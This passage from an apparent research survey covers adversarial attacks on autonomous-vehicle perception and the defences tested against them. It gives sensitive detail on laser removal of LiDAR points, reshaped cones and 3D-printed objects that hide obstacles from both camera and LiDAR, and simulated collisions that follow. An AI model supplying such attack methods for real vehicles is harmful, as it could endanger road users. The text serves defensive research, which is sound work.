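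Tu and colleagues then trained the fusion detector on the attack, updating the object five times for each update of the detector. On Xenith, this cut the share of cars hidden from 43.2% to 7.8%. The share of attacks that caused any error, whether a hidden car or a false detection, fell from 49.8% to 15.0%, and clean AP dropped by only half a point. Adding layers that smooth the image features lowered the two rates to 3.6% and 10.8%. JPEG compression, a common image defence, made almost no difference.

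Even the best version produced false detections in 7.5% of cases. Training corrected missed cars much better than false detections, probably because it doesn't repair the matching between pixels and points. The researchers report these results only for the attack on both sensors, so it's unclear how much robustness each branch gained. They also warn that the training may not carry over to unseen attacks.

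### Training one sensor can weaken the other

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, tested how adversarial training on one sensor affects the other. They built early- and late-fusion versions of YOLOv4, an image detector, that took the LiDAR scan as a depth map with the gaps filled in. The networks predicted 2D boxes on the image. For training, they used one-step attacks that changed pixel values by up to 2 or moved LiDAR points by up to 30 centimetres per coordinate. Some attacks altered the whole input and others only the areas inside cars' boxes.

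Training on whole-image attacks made the networks much more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks. Training on LiDAR attacks also tended to weaken them against image attacks, but less severely. One late-fusion network, trained on LiDAR attacks inside cars' bounding boxes, lost no robustness to image attacks. For early fusion, training on whole-image attacks even reduced robustness to most image attacks.

A possible reason is that a network trained on unreliable images learns to depend more on LiDAR, which makes a LiDAR attack more harmful. But part of the apparent loss comes from lower accuracy even without an attack. On Waymo, whole-image training cut the early-fusion network's clean mAP from 0.361 to 0.200, so its mAP will be low under any attack, even one that does no further damage. The study compares raw mAP instead of mAP ratios, so it doesn't separate the two effects.

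Training on both sensors together reduced these problems but raised robustness only slightly. Attacks restricted to cars' boxes nearly always gave better results in joint training, even when the test attack covered the whole input. They also cost less clean accuracy, as these mAP figures for KITTI show:

| Attacks used in training | Early fusion | Late fusion | AVOD (cars only) |
|---|---|---|---|
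| None | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
| Whole image | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 |
| Whole LiDAR scan | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 |
| Both sensors, whole input | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 |
| Both sensors, inside cars' boxes | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 |

AVOD, a fusion detector that views the LiDAR scan from above, was much more sensitive to LiDAR attacks than the YOLO networks. Wang and colleagues think that filling in the depth map smooths out part of each shift, whereas AVOD's top-down map preserves it. LiDAR attacks barely affected the early-fusion network on KITTI, perhaps because it made little use of LiDAR. AVOD's results are therefore more informative about driving detectors, and they showed the same trade-off. Training on one sensor slightly improved robustness to attacks on that sensor but reduced robustness to attacks on the other, while joint training improved both. The tests used only 202 images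 from Waymo and 118 from KITTI.

The study also found that fusion networks are more robust to an attack on one sensor than networks that use only that sensor. This is compatible with the results on Xenith, since a camera helps against an attack on the LiDAR, but the attacker can attack the camera instead.

### Teaching the network which sensor to ignore

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, trained only the fusion step and left the networks that process each sensor unchanged. Their KITTI detector has three inputs: a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a second depth map computed from a pair of stereo cameras. An added "odd-one-out" network compares the features z of the k inputs. It outputs the probability o_i that input i is the attacked one, and a final probability that all inputs are clean. The detector then combines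 k + 1 fusion networks:

$$z_{out} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i(z)\, e_i(z)$$

Here e_i uses every input except i, and e_{k+1} uses them all. If the odd-one-out network assigns a probability of 0.9 to an attack on the LiDAR and 0.1 to no attack, the version that ignores the LiDAR gets 90% of the weight.

During training, PGD attacks each input in turn. The odd-one-out network learns to identify the attacked input, and the fusion networks learn to detect objects despite the attack. This requires training only about 3% of the detector's weights. The table gives AP for cars of moderate difficulty.

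| Fusion method | Clean | Camera attacked | LiDAR attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined features, ordinary training | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Learned gates, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out, trained on attacks | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Attacked input left out entirely | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

After ordinary training, two clean inputs couldn't compensate for one attacked input. The odd-one-out method came within about five points of a detector given the correct input to leave out. It identified the attacked input in 93.5 to 98.2% of cases, and replacing these identifications with random guesses cut AP under LiDAR attack to 1.8. These results show no trade-off between sensors like the one Wang and colleagues found, probably because the training covers attacks on every input and a separate network selects which inputs to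 rely on.

The attacker knew the whole defence, which makes this a fairer test than many on classifiers. However, PGD ran for only ten steps. The gradients of the odd-one-out probabilities are very small when those probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so a longer attack might do considerably more damage.

Identifying an attacked input by majority vote would also be harder on a real vehicle. The stereo depth map comes from cameras, so a painted pattern could corrupt two of the three inputs and make the LiDAR appear to be the faulty one. With only one camera and one LiDAR, a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. Yang and colleagues limit their method to three or more inputs and leave physical attacks and simultaneous attacks on several sensors to future work.

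### Objects that both sensors miss

A single physical object can evade both camera and LiDAR detectors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) reshaped ordinary objects so that neither detector would report them. They started from a digital traffic cone one metre high and moved each vertex of its surface by up to 2 centimetres per coordinate. The attack simulated how a camera and a LiDAR would record the cone, then used gradients from both detectors to adjust its shape.

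Apollo's LiDAR detector sorts points into cells, which blocks the gradient, so the group replaced the sharp cell boundaries with a smooth approximation during the attack. The resulting gradient attack succeeded in all 100 scenes, compared with 9% of scenes for a search without gradients and 8% for random dents of similar size.

An attack counted as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so a rule that accepts a detection from either sensor would also have missed it. The group tested four combinations of LiDAR and camera detectors from Apollo and Autoware. Cones and benches went undetected in every scene, and toy cars went undetected in 91 to 97% of scenes. When the attack optimised one cone for many viewing positions, over 95% of attempts succeeded at distances of 5 to 35 metres.

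The evidence from physical tests is less complete. In a LiDAR-only test with an HDL-64E on a car, an older Apollo detector detected an ordinary 75-centimetre box in 84 of 99 scans, but a 3D-printed adversarial cube in only one of 108. The test combining LiDAR and camera used a small model road, a phone camera and a cone at about one-seventh scale. The fused detectors detected the normal cone at 19 of 20 positions and the adversarial one at only two. If the 2-centimetre limit on shape changes was scaled down with the cone, the changes were only 3 millimetres deep, well below the VLP-16 LiDAR's typical error of 3 centimetres, so the LiDAR probably could not have registered them.

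In the LGSVL driving simulator, Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. Cao and colleagues point out that an attacker could fill the cone with granite or metal.

This attack resembles the perturbations used in ordinary adversarial training more than most physical attacks do. On a one-metre object, the common budget of ε = 0.05 equals 2.5 centimetres per coordinate, slightly more than the cone's corners moved. Training a LiDAR detector on small shifts might therefore help it detect such a cone. If it did but the camera still missed the cone, a rule that accepts either sensor would report the cone, while a rule that requires both sensors to agree would not.

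### Removal attacks on detectors and fusion

*You Can't See Me*, by Yulong Cao and others, measured the effects of removing LiDAR points, from the sensor through to the driving decision. A laser device made a VLP-16 sensor discard all points, about 80 per degree, in a sector up to 45 degrees wide.

The researchers simulated the attack on 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles from KITTI, all 6 to 28 metres away and normally easy to detect. They widened the empty sector one degree at a time until each system stopped detecting the object. The table shows the average width needed.

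| System | Pedestrian | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 2° | 6° |
| Apollo | 3° | 15° |
| Autoware | 8° | 23° |
| All points removed | 8° | 24° |

PointPillars stopped detecting vehicles when only about a quarter of the full angle was empty. Autoware, which simply groups nearby points, kept detecting them until almost no points remained, so training PointPillars on data with missing points could narrow the gap. But no training can make a LiDAR detector see an object that has no points left, and the attacker emptied 45 degrees, far more than the 24 needed.

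Camera–LiDAR fusion did not make up for the missing points. The next table shows the share of objects that three fusion systems detected at their default overlap thresholds.

| Fusion system | Pedestrians: no attack / 4° / 8° | Vehicles: no attack / 15° / 24° |
|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73% / 4% / 4% | 72% / 8% / 6% |
| AVOD | 80% / 4% / 3% | 82% / 6% / 8% |
| Autoware | 63% / 4% / 0% | 44% / 1% / 0% |

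Autoware reports a fused object only if the LiDAR and camera detections overlap by at least 50%. If the LiDAR detection disappears, the camera detection has nothing to match, so the system drops an object that is clearly visible in the image. Frustum-ConvNet, by contrast, still found 29% of the vehicles after their LiDAR points were completely removed, averaged over looser and stricter overlap thresholds. The camera image apparently provided enough information to detect a car but not to locate it precisely.

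### Existing defences against removal

*You Can't See Me* also tested two defences designed for other attacks. CARLO, which rejects boxes that too many laser beams pass through, made vehicles slightly easier to hide. The empty sector needed to hide a vehicle averaged 7.98 degrees with CARLO, compared with 8.77 for PointPillars alone. When a few points of a real car survive the attack, CARLO can misclassify the car as a sparse fake and reject its box.

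The other defence looks for the shadow behind a hidden object and then for leftover points in front of that shadow. It detected none of the attacks when no points were left. The researchers extended it to flag any large shadow without a matching object. This caught 91.2% of attacks but also raised an alarm in 17.5% of normal scenes, which would be nearly twice a second at ten scans per second if the alarms were independent.

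A simpler check, which sorts all points by horizontal angle and raises an alarm if it finds a gap wider than one degree, worked far better. It caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 recorded ones, with false alarms in 0.02% of about 7,480 KITTI scans, and took 7.9 milliseconds per scan. But an attacker who knew about the check could fill the gap by placing one distant fake point in each degree. The random points left by Sato and colleagues' high-frequency removal attack might also fill it. An alarm also doesn't restore the pedestrian's missing points, so the vehicle still needs a safe response, such as slowing down or relying on the camera.

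### From missing points to a collision

The researchers then ran Apollo in LGSVL on a single-lane road, where it accelerated to 32 km/h towards a stationary car or pedestrian. They assumed the attack removed every point in a sector of 5 or 10 degrees and started it 10 to 50 metres before the obstacle. Without the attack, Apollo slowed and stopped more than 10 metres away. With a 5-degree sector, Apollo could accelerate and hit the obstacle, even when the obstacle was inside the sector for just 40% of the driving time.

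Geometry explains how a partial removal can be enough. An empty sector of angle Δθ covers a width w at distance d:

$$w = 2d\,\sin(\Delta\theta/2)$$

A 5-degree sector covers 1.7 metres at 20 metres but only 0.9 metres at 10 metres, so the obstacle gradually reappears as the vehicle approaches. The vehicle can then stop in time only if

$$d > \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where v is its speed and a its deceleration. (The paper prints this inequality the other way round.) At 32 km/h with hard braking of 6 m/s², the vehicle needs 6.6 metres. A pedestrian 60 centimetres wide stays completely hidden until about 7 metres, so a delay of one scan, during which the vehicle travels 0.9 metres, already makes a collision likely. At 60 km/h, the stopping distance grows to 23 metres.

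Aiming at a moving vehicle is harder in practice than in the simulation. In the physical tests, a camera tracked the LiDAR and a motorised mount steered the laser. The target object was either a pedestrian in front of a slow robot or a traffic cone in front of a car driving at about 5 km/h.

| Share of the obstacle's points removed | Robot, 0.1 m/s | Car, about 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.4% | 83.6% |
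| At least 95% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| At least 90% | 95.9% | 92.7% |

The often-quoted success rate of 92.7% applies to a car at walking pace, starting 5 metres from the cone. The attack weakened with distance and in daylight. Sato and colleagues got stronger results with better optics, including on moving vehicles, which suggests that these limits came largely from the equipment.

### How long an error has to last

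A driving system's tracker links detections across scans, so the system doesn't react to each scan separately. The tracker usually keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it, and often waits for several detections before it accepts a new one. The number of scans required to drop or accept an object differs between systems.

Suppose a tracker drops a car after ten missed scans in a row, which is one second at ten scans per second. If an attack had a 50% chance of hiding the car in each scan, independently of the others, it would hide the car in all ten scans of a given run only about 0.1% of the time. With a 92.7% chance per scan, that would rise to 47%. Tracking therefore compensates well for occasional missed detections but gives little protection against an attack that works in nearly every scan.

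Physical objects tend to cause lasting errors because the same shape misleads the detector in each scan. Apollo's detector missed the 3D-printed cube in 107 of 108 scans. Laser attacks are more intermittent when the aim is poor, but even the 2019 attack on Apollo usually kept working over the following scans.

Longer memory also delays the response to real objects. A tracker that requires five detections before accepting a new object rejects brief fakes, but it reacts half a second late to a real pedestrian, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time.

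Cho, Cao and colleagues, in *ADoPT*, use time in another way, by checking whether the points in a new scan fit the previous ten scans, or one second of driving:

1. A small network estimates how each point moves between successive scans. ADoPT fits this network again for each new pair of scans.
2. ADoPT uses these motions to shift the ten earlier scans to the present and merges them.
3. It adds the new scan and groups nearby points into clusters.
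4. It discards every cluster that contains an earlier point. Large clusters made up entirely of new points suggest an injected object.

Fake points can spoil the motion estimate, because the network may move real points towards them. ADoPT therefore adds a penalty when points on the same object move differently:

$$L_{coh} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert_2$$

Here v_i is the estimated movement of point i, M_ij is 1 if points i and j belong to the same cluster and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of clustered points.

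Cho and colleagues used nuScenes to compare ADoPT with CARLO and with 3D-TC2, which checks whether detected boxes move consistently. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm when the attacker injected up to 200 points.

| Method | Normal scans (false alarms) | Fake car | Fake cyclist | Fake pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
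| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

On nuScenes, CARLO raised alarms about as often without an attack as with one, though it had worked much better on KITTI. Cho and colleagues attribute the failure to bounding boxes that fit the objects poorly, and the 32-beam scans of nuScenes may make this worse.

ADoPT's results also need some caution. The evaluation used different clustering settings for dense fake objects and for sparse ones of up to 64 points, but a vehicle wouldn't know which to expect. With the sparse settings, ADoPT caught 85.4% of fake cars and had a false-alarm rate of 9.3%. It took 2.1 seconds per check, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres. A faster version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the detection accuracy.

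The tests covered fakes that appear in a single scan. A fake that persists becomes part of the history that ADoPT uses to check later scans, unless the system deletes it first. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting suspicious points immediately, but a 2.1-second delay would let in about 20 more scans before the first alarm. Removal attacks, which make points vanish, are outside the method's current scope because it checks only for points that appear.

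### Detection scores and crash rates

The collision tests in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* and *You Can't See Me* used Apollo's standard models. Adversarially trained fusion detectors were scored on individual images and scans, without a planner or a moving vehicle. These results show that training can remove many detection errors, but not how many collisions it would prevent.

After adversarial training, the rooftop object still hid 7.8% of cars from MMF, but this rate does not measure how dangerous the misses would be on the road. If the detector missed the same cars in every scan, tracking would save none of them, whereas if it missed every car in a random 7.8% of scans, tracking would absorb almost all the errors.

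The overlap threshold creates a similar problem. A car counts as hidden from MMF if the best box overlaps it by only 65%, yet a planner would still brake for that box. Conversely, a detector might find 95% of cars but detect the rest too late for the vehicle to stop. False detections also matter, because an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision.

New software makes such tests easier to set up. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) connects the CARLA driving simulator to SUMO, which simulates traffic, and Artery, which simulates radio messages between vehicles. One configuration file controls the scene and the attack. The framework can alter LiDAR points, fake a vehicle's GPS position or broadcast false messages from vehicles that don't exist. It can also pass the resulting data to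 other driving software.

So far, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues have reported only detection scores for an ordinary SECOND detector. The detector kept 73% of its mAP when the attack shifted points by up to 10 centimetres, 92% when the attack removed 1% of the points, and 78% when it added 300 points. The team edited the points digitally and did not measure braking or collisions.

A direct test of adversarial training would run the same driving system twice, once with a standard LiDAR detector and once with a trained one:

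1. Optimise a physical object or a laser pattern separately against each complete system, including its camera and tracker.
2. Start the attack at several distances and speeds, and keep it running as the vehicle approaches.
3. Record collisions, the speed at impact and the distance at which braking begins.
4. Drive the same routes without an attack and count unnecessary emergency stops and missed obstacles.

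The test would also need many runs. Apollo had no collisions with a normal cone in 100 runs, but at 95% confidence its true collision rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that a trained detector keeps the rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a collision.
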